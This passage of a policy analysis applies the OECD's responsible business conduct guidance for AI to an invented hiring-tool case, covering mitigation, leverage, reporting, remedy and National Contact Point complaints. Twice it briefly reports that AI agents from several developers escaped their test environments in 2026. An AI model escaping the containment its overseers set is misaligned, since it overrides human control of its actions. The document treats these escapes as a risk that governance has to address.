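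People also need enough information to challenge a result. The OECD accepts that explanations can reduce accuracy or raise costs, so a developer may give only the main factors behind a decision. That would often be enough for a rejected job applicant, who could contest a low score if told it was due to a career break. A letter saying only that other candidates were stronger would give the applicant nothing specific to challenge.

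A developer can release a system gradually as it learns about the risks. The vendor might begin with three retailers and compare pass rates by age for a few months before selling to others. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar approach for open-weight models, with tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of the context. Care at this stage matters more for open-weight models because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

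Developers can also refuse risky customers, limit how much output a user can generate, filter results or prohibit particular uses. The hiring vendor could forbid customers to reject applicants automatically. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the OECD wants development and deployment to stop until the company can manage the risk. It recommends deciding beforehand who may order a stop and whether the order is binding. The vendor would then not have to settle these questions with its sales department during a crisis. A suspended model should pass extensive tests, ideally involving outsiders, before it returns to use. If no adequate fix exists, the developer may have to retire it.

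Some risks arise before there is a customer to check. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) note in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their test environments in 2026. The OECD asks developers to consider risks before release, but its examples are model theft and internal misuse.

The human rights group Manushya Foundation objects that the OECD only asks companies to "consider" measures. This is partly fair. The OECD asks developers to "consider" gradual release, monitoring how customers use a system and turning away risky users. But it says a company should stop any harm it is already causing or contributing to.

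The OECD and BSR also disagree about how much risk a company may accept. The OECD recommends thresholds for risk tolerance and lets companies weigh a safety measure against the benefits of using the system. BSR argues that neither is acceptable for human rights risks, because benefits to some people do not cancel harm to others. By that reasoning, the hiring vendor could not excuse the age gap by pointing to the hours its tool saves recruiters. But BSR allows companies to address the most severe harms first, so thresholds that only set priorities would probably satisfy both.

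### What user companies can do

The OECD gives user companies less guidance. For AI that informs decisions about operations, it suggests telling workers about the system's design and purpose, giving them rights over data about them, setting up a complaint procedure and offering training. For AI in products and services, it suggests independent tests where technically feasible.

Read literally, these suggestions leave a gap for the retailer. Hiring is an operational decision, so the suggestion to test does not clearly apply, and the suggestions on engagement concern workers, not applicants. The retailer should test the tool anyway. It could run the same CVs through the tool twice, changing only the dates that reveal each applicant's age, and compare the scores. It could also ask older applicants and its staff representatives what they want to know about the ranking.

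### Using leverage

A company linked to harm can raise the matter with the other firm's managers, agree on a plan with deadlines, offer longer contracts in return for improvement, go to regulators, or warn that it may leave. The OECD adds that the company can help with training or finance. In the hiring case, the model developer could guarantee the annotation firm a year of orders if the firm raises pay enough to cover basic needs. This would probably help the 40 annotators more than a new clause in a code of conduct, because the firm could afford the higher pay.

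Leverage is usually greatest before a contract is signed. At that stage, the retailer could insist on quarterly pass rates by age and the right to suspend the tool without penalty. Sellers may keep some leverage afterwards. The OECD notes that they can restrict updates, customer support or access to the servers on which a system runs. A developer that hosts its model can cut off an abusive customer the same day, but one that has released the weights can rely only on its licence, which the OECD acknowledges may be difficult to enforce.

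Companies with little influence over a vendor can act together, within the limits of competition law. If a vendor had 400 customers of equal size, each would provide 0.25% of its revenue, and the vendor could safely ignore any one of them. Forty customers asking for the same age test would together provide 10%.

The OECD also recommends concentrating on "control points", where a few companies deal with many others. Its examples for AI are chip manufacturers, foundation models and very large online platforms. A buyer checks whether the company at the control point carries out its own due diligence. If it does, the buyer has "some comfort" and doesn't have to examine every firm further along the chain.

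The idea works well for the annotators' pay, because one model developer may buy from many annotation firms and can see their terms. It is much less useful for the age gap, because even a model developer with excellent procedures would not know how this retailer's tool treats older applicants.

### What investors can do

Investors can press the AI companies they fund. According to the OECD, annual venture capital investment in AI rose from about $6.4 billion in 2012 to $147 billion in 2024. The OECD suggests that investors ask why a company is adopting AI, raise concerns privately, file shareholder resolutions, vote against directors and, as a last resort, sell their stake. Investors can also become responsible for harm themselves. In an example from the 2018 Guidance, an investor with a seat on a steel plant's board votes against equipment to treat the plant's waste water, which moves the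 investor closer to contributing to the pollution.

There is some evidence that investor pressure works. Since 2022, a coalition of investors has approached 44 companies without public AI principles, from a benchmark of 150. The OECD reports that this helped push 14 more companies to announce principles in 2023, bringing the total to 47. Some might have done so anyway, as AI was attracting a lot of attention that year and announcing principles is much easier than changing a product.

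In *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes, Fehlinger and colleagues (2026) report that investors have no common way to judge whether AI companies live up to the OECD's principles. They put AI's share of all venture capital in 2025 at 61%. With investors competing to put so much money into the same companies, one who asks difficult questions may lose the deal to one who does not.

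### When a company cannot leave

Ending a business relationship is a last resort, for when attempts to reduce the harm have failed or have no chance of working, or when the harm is too severe. The OECD wants companies to consider who would suffer from the decision and to give notice where feasible. If the model developer dropped the annotation firm without notice, the 40 underpaid workers might end up with no pay.

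In 2018 the OECD observed that leverage often depends on "a real possibility of disengagement". In the AI Guidance, it admits that some developers of general-purpose AI and some chip manufacturers are "difficult or impossible to disengage from". Leverage is therefore likely to be weakest over the most powerful companies in the chain, which are also the control points on which the OECD tells everyone else to concentrate.

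When a company cannot leave a supplier, the OECD recommends that it report the problem internally, keep monitoring the supplier and reconsider the relationship when circumstances change. The company may also wish to explain publicly why it is staying. These steps put little pressure on the supplier, and joint demands from many customers or a complaint to a regulator would probably achieve more.

Companies should not be quick to claim that they cannot leave a supplier. The 2018 Guidance calls a supplier crucial only if its product is essential and there is no reasonable alternative. The hiring vendor may be able to choose among several models, though switching will not help if their developers all use the same badly run annotation platform. It can also end part of the relationship by keeping a model for writing job advertisements but no longer using it to rank people.

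The retailer has the weakest excuse for not acting, because it is causing the age gap and its duty to stop does not depend on its leverage over anyone. Even if the contract ran for another four years, the retailer could switch off the ranking and have recruiters read the applications while it kept paying for the tool.

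## Tracking results, reporting them and repairing harm

Suppose the retailer keeps its hiring tool but has the vendor retrain it on corrected labels. Over the following year, the tool passes 27% of applicants aged 50 or over, up from 18%, while the younger group's rate stays at 30%. If 10,000 older people apply each year, 2,700 now pass instead of 1,800. At the younger group's rate, 3,000 would pass, so 300 people a year still lose out, compared with 1,200 before.

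### Step 4: finding out whether harm has fallen

In step 4, a company can count what it has done much more easily than it can show that harm has fallen. The retailer could truthfully report that it had trained 200 recruiters, met the vendor four times and paid for a bias test, even if the older group's pass rate had stayed at 18%. It should still keep these counts, because if results don't improve, it will need to know whether the measure failed or nobody carried it out.

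| Invented harm | Evidence of activity | Evidence of less harm |
|---|---|---|
| Age gap | The vendor retrained the tool | The gap in pass rates, interviews and job offers shrinks |
| Leak | Staff completed security training | The retailer holds fewer old files, and hired testers who try to break in get less data |
| Low pay | The annotation firm signed a code of conduct | Payslips show that the 40 annotators earn enough for their basic needs |

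The leak is the hardest of these to track. Its chance of happening is 2% a year, so the retailer would probably avoid one next year even if it did nothing, and a year without a leak is little evidence that its precautions work. The retailer therefore has to measure the things that make a leak likely or damaging.

Looking only at the older group's pass rate can also be misleading. If the younger group's rate had risen to 45% over the same year, 1,800 older applicants would have lost out, more than before the retraining. Sample size matters too. A gap of three percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance across 10,000 older applicants, but could easily be at a single shop with 100.

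The OECD suggests testing systems in conditions close to real use, recording the test data and measures, arranging internal or outside audits, and checking periodically that suppliers have done what they agreed to. It also wants companies to ask whether their engagement with stakeholders was timely, accessible and safe. An annotator, for example, is unlikely to complain about pay in front of a manager. The retailer should repeat the age test whenever the vendor updates the tool, because an update could undo the repair.

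Companies should also reconsider whether the risks they accepted earlier are still acceptable. The retailer's remaining gap of three points would fall below a five-point threshold for telling senior management. But 300 people a year would still be disadvantaged, so the retailer would do better to lower the threshold than to close the case.

### Step 5: what to publish

In step 5, the OECD asks a company to publish:

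- its RBC policies, including voluntary commitments
- the significant harms and risks it has found, and how it ranked them
- what it has done or plans to do about them, with timelines, test details and outcomes where possible
- how it tracks results and handles serious incidents and errors
- any remediation it has provided or helped with
- how stakeholders took part
- what its AI systems can and cannot do, and which uses are unsuitable
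- meaningful information about major new releases
- for developers and operators, incidents and attempts to get around safeguards.

If a company causes or contributes to a human rights harm, the OECD expects it to go beyond a public report and give the people at risk all the information relevant to them, promptly and in an accessible form. In the hiring case, the retailer would send the applicants a letter as well as including a paragraph in its sustainability report.

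Companies may withhold information for reasons of commercial confidentiality, competition law or security. An endnote adds that disclosure should not impose unreasonable costs, and that companies need not reveal anything that could endanger their competitive position unless investors need the information to make decisions and would be misled without it. The endnote makes no similar exception for workers or job applicants.

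The vendor could therefore cite competition as a reason not to explain exactly how its tool ranks people. It would have a much weaker case for hiding pass rates by age, which reveal very little about how the software works. The retailer also has those figures and could publish them, unless it has signed a contract that forbids this.

### What companies disclose in the Hiroshima reports

The closest evidence on what AI companies disclose comes from a separate voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework. The G7 launched the process in 2023, and the OECD runs the reporting. Organisations describe how they follow a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI, under seven themes such as risk evaluation, security and incident management. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a November 2026 blog post, counts 25 reports in 2025 and 31 between June and September 2026. The 2026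 reports used a simpler form with tick boxes and descriptions.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a January 2026 Brookings Institution study, reviews the 24 reports available by late November 2025. It also draws on 110 survey responses, with researchers the largest group, and on interviews with developers, deployers, civil society groups and people who had helped design the scheme. Nine of the organisations that filed reports were from Japan and seven from the United States, and 18 had at least 250 employees. The filers included developers of large models, telecoms operators and data service providers.

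The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on models. Most answers were general and difficult to verify. Organisations often described a process without making clear whether they already used it or only planned to. They wrote about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or test scores.

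In the terms of step 4, this is mostly evidence of activity, partly because many questions on the form were only about whether an organisation did something. But Bogen and colleagues also found that some leading model developers relied on links to their own policy documents and were vague about how the policies worked in practice. They recommend adding quantitative measures, separating current practices from plans, and stating which parts of a report outsiders have audited. They also found that filing can help a company internally, for example by showing that nobody is responsible for a particular risk.

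The 2026 reports make it easier to count practices. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little human direction. Twenty of these report specific ways of identifying the risks of agents. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. Others may do so without reporting it, but eight is low given that several developers' agents escaped their test environments that year.

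The OECD does not check whether the reports are true. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm only that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links. The OECD can remove an organisation for giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report, but because staff do not look for such problems, an outsider will usually have to find them.

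The reports are therefore evidence of disclosure, not of compliance with the AI Guidance. The 2025 reports came out before the guidance existed, and all the reports concern a different code. The OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with other frameworks. The organisations also volunteered, so they are probably more willing to disclose than most.

### Step 6: who owes a remedy, and in what form

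Step 6 is about repairing harm. Its aim is to restore people, where possible, to the situation they would be in if the harm had not happened. None of the seven Hiroshima themes is specifically about repairing harm.

In the hiring case, the retailer owes the rejected applicants a remedy, and so does the vendor if it failed to test for age bias. The model developer only has to use its leverage on the vendor. The OECD gives no formula for dividing the cost, so the retailer and the vendor would be wise to agree on a split in their contract.

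The OECD lists five forms of remedy, which a company can combine:

| Form | Meaning | Possible use for the rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Putting people back where they would have been | A new review of their applications, and interviews for current vacancies |
| Compensation | Money for losses that someone can estimate | Payment for lost earnings or the lost chance of a job |
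| Rehabilitation | Medical, psychological, legal or social help | Legal advice, or counselling for anyone whom a long search for work has made ill |
| Satisfaction | Acknowledgement, an apology or sanctions | A letter admitting that the tool put older applicants at a disadvantage |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | Changes that prevent the harm in future | Published pass rates by age, and a rule for switching off the tool if the gap widens |

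The retailer does not know who the 1,200 people are. It rejected 8,200 older applicants in the first year, and 7,000 of them would have failed even at the younger group's pass rate. Since all applicants in the example are equally qualified, nothing in the files separates the 1,200 from the rest, so the retailer would have to write to all 8,200. It could then offer 1,200 interviews as vacancies arise, and draw lots if more than 1,200 people want one.

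Compensation is even more difficult. Suppose one in ten applicants who pass the screening gets a job, and each person who misses out loses €5,000 before finding other work. The age gap then cost 120 people a job and €600,000 altogether. Dividing that sum among 8,200 people would give each about €73, far less than the 120 lost and more than most of the others did. An interview for a real vacancy would probably be worth more to most of them. The OECD offers no method for dealing with harm that is visible only in statistics, although biased software will often cause such harm.

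Remedy can also conflict with prevention. The retailer has good reason to delete old application files to limit the damage from a leak, but if it deletes everything, it will be unable to contact the applicants. It could keep names, contact details and age groups in a separate, restricted file until it has dealt with the claims. It will also need a procedure for the 300 people a year who lose out after the retraining.

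### Few other frameworks cover remedy

A company that relies on another AI framework may never plan how to repair harm, which is step 6 of the OECD guidance. The OECD's tables match 18 frameworks to step 1 but only seven to step 6. Those seven do not include the EU AI Act, the US NIST framework or the Hiroshima code.

Some of the seven matches are also loose. For the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the OECD lists the article on terms and conditions. It also matches that article to step 1. Article 12 of the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive is a much better match because it covers remediation for actual harm.

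Victims may still have rights where an entry is missing. A rejected applicant, for example, may be able to sue under discrimination law. But a retailer could follow the NIST framework carefully and still have no plan for the people its tool has already turned away.

### Taking a complaint to a National Contact Point

If the retailer refuses to help, the applicants can also complain to a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that governments run in 52 countries. People or organisations from anywhere can complain about a company that operates in or from one of these countries, and the OECD says they do not need a lawyer. OECD Watch's *Complaints* (2024), a guide to filing, advises making the complaint part of a broader strategy because participation is voluntary for companies.

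If a case concerns several countries, their NCPs first agree on which will lead. The lead NCP then makes an initial assessment of whether the issues deserve further examination. If it accepts the case, it offers its "good offices", usually mediation, to help the two sides reach an agreement. It closes the case with a final statement, which may contain recommendations. Some NCPs also determine whether the company observed the MNE Guidelines. Later, the NCP is expected to follow up on what the company has done.

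NCPs received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58, according to the OECD's annual report, *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). Individuals filed 71% of them. NCPs closed 56 cases that year, having accepted 30 and turned down 26. They accepted 39% of the closed cases from individuals, 63% of those from trade unions and 86% of those from NGOs. The union figure is based on only eight cases, but a rejected applicant would still be wise to look for a union or NGO to bring the complaint.

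Seven of the 30 accepted cases ended in agreement. In another seven, the NCP determined that the company had not observed the MNE Guidelines. No determination went in a company's favour. The most common reason for not reaching agreement was that the company declined mediation, although this happened less often than in 2024.

An NCP can recommend specific remedies. In December 2025, the Norwegian NCP found that the telecoms company Telenor should take an active role in remediation after selling its business in Myanmar. It recommended that Telenor continue talks on a scheme to support people there whose digital records put them at risk.

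The process is slow, however. Cases that NCPs concluded in 2025 took 29 months on average, against a guideline of 12 to 14 months. In that time, the original hiring tool would exclude another 2,900 older applicants. Follow-up is also patchy. NCPs planned it for 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but they reported on only six cases in 2025. Two of the companies had carried out all the recommendations, two had carried out none, and the NCPs drew no conclusion in the other two cases. Lack of staff is one likely cause, since 38% of NCPs have the equivalent of one full-time employee or less.

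OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2025* (2026) analyses the complaints from communities and NGOs that concluded in 2025. It finds that many complaints contributed to remedy or changed business practices, but that NCPs perform unevenly. OECD Watch argues that voluntary standards are not enough to make companies act responsibly and that governments need to regulate. The OECD's figures on follow-up support this view, because a company can ignore a recommendation with few consequences. However, they do not show that victims would get a faster result under binding law, since court cases can also take years.

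### A precedent from the spyware trade

One of the most useful NCP cases for sellers of AI concerns spyware. In February 2013, Privacy International and four other groups complained to the UK NCP about Gamma International, the company behind the surveillance software FinFisher. Privacy International's *OECD Complaint v. Gamma (Surveillance Technology Exports from UK to Bahrain)* recounts their allegation that Gamma had exported its products to Bahrain, where the authorities used such products in the arrest and torture of dissidents.

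The UK National Contact Point (NCP) accepted the complaint in June 2013, although neither side had provided direct evidence of a sale. Privacy International's *OECD complaint* quotes the NCP as reasoning that there was evidence someone might have used the software against Bahraini activists, and that this was enough to raise the question of whether Gamma had done appropriate due diligence. The NCP stressed that accepting a complaint did not mean the company had done anything wrong.

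In its final statement of December 2014, the NCP still could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but found that the company had acted inconsistently with the MNE Guidelines. Citizen Lab's *OECD Finds Actions of Gamma International to be in Violation* reports that the NCP criticised Gamma's lack of a human rights policy and the obstacles its lawyer had raised. The NCP recommended that Gamma look beyond sanctions lists to international evidence and government advice, join industry schemes for good practice, communicate more openly, and cooperate with official remedy processes for victims of misuse.

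The UK National Contact Point (NCP) asked Gamma for an update, but the company never replied. The NCP's *Follow up statement after recommendations in complaint from Privacy International* (2016) concludes that Gamma had made "no progress (or effort)" towards meeting the recommendations. The NCP understood that Gamma had stopped trading in 2013, though it still existed as a company.

The case matters for AI because the NCP judged the seller's own checks without proof that the seller had supplied the government accused of the abuse. A company like the one in the OECD's warehouse scenario, which sold surveillance software to an employer with a bad record, could expect to be judged the same way. The developer of a general-purpose model would have a better defence, because its product has many harmless uses. The case is much less encouraging for victims, because the follow-up statement gives no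 sign that any activist received a remedy.

### Complaints about AI

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of an NCP complaint based on the AI Guidance. The OECD says the role of NCPs in AI cases "may continue to evolve". In 2025, NCPs received 13 complaints about the information and communication sector, which includes AI and social media companies, nearly double the sector's historical average.

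Complaints about technology sales can fail early. Justice for Iran reports that the Canadian National Contact Point (NCP) declined to pursue a complaint about the alleged sale of Genetec surveillance products in Iran. The complainants had argued that due diligence must extend to distributors and other sales partners. Whether it does will also matter for AI vendors that sell through resellers.

The case closest to AI so far concerns Uber. In April 2021, an international alliance of app-based transport workers complained to the Dutch NCP about drivers' pay, their safety and the way Uber blocked their accounts. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation. In May 2025, the NCP found that Uber's deactivation practices did not meet the standards for transparency, non-discrimination and effective grievance mechanisms. According to the OECD, the NCP gave particular weight to the risks of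 algorithmic decision-making and to alleged racial bias. It also found failings in due diligence on drivers' earnings and in Uber's engagement with drivers.

The retailer's applicants could make a similar argument, since software helped reject them and they may have had no effective way to challenge the result. But they would need evidence of the age gap, and perhaps only the retailer and the vendor have it.
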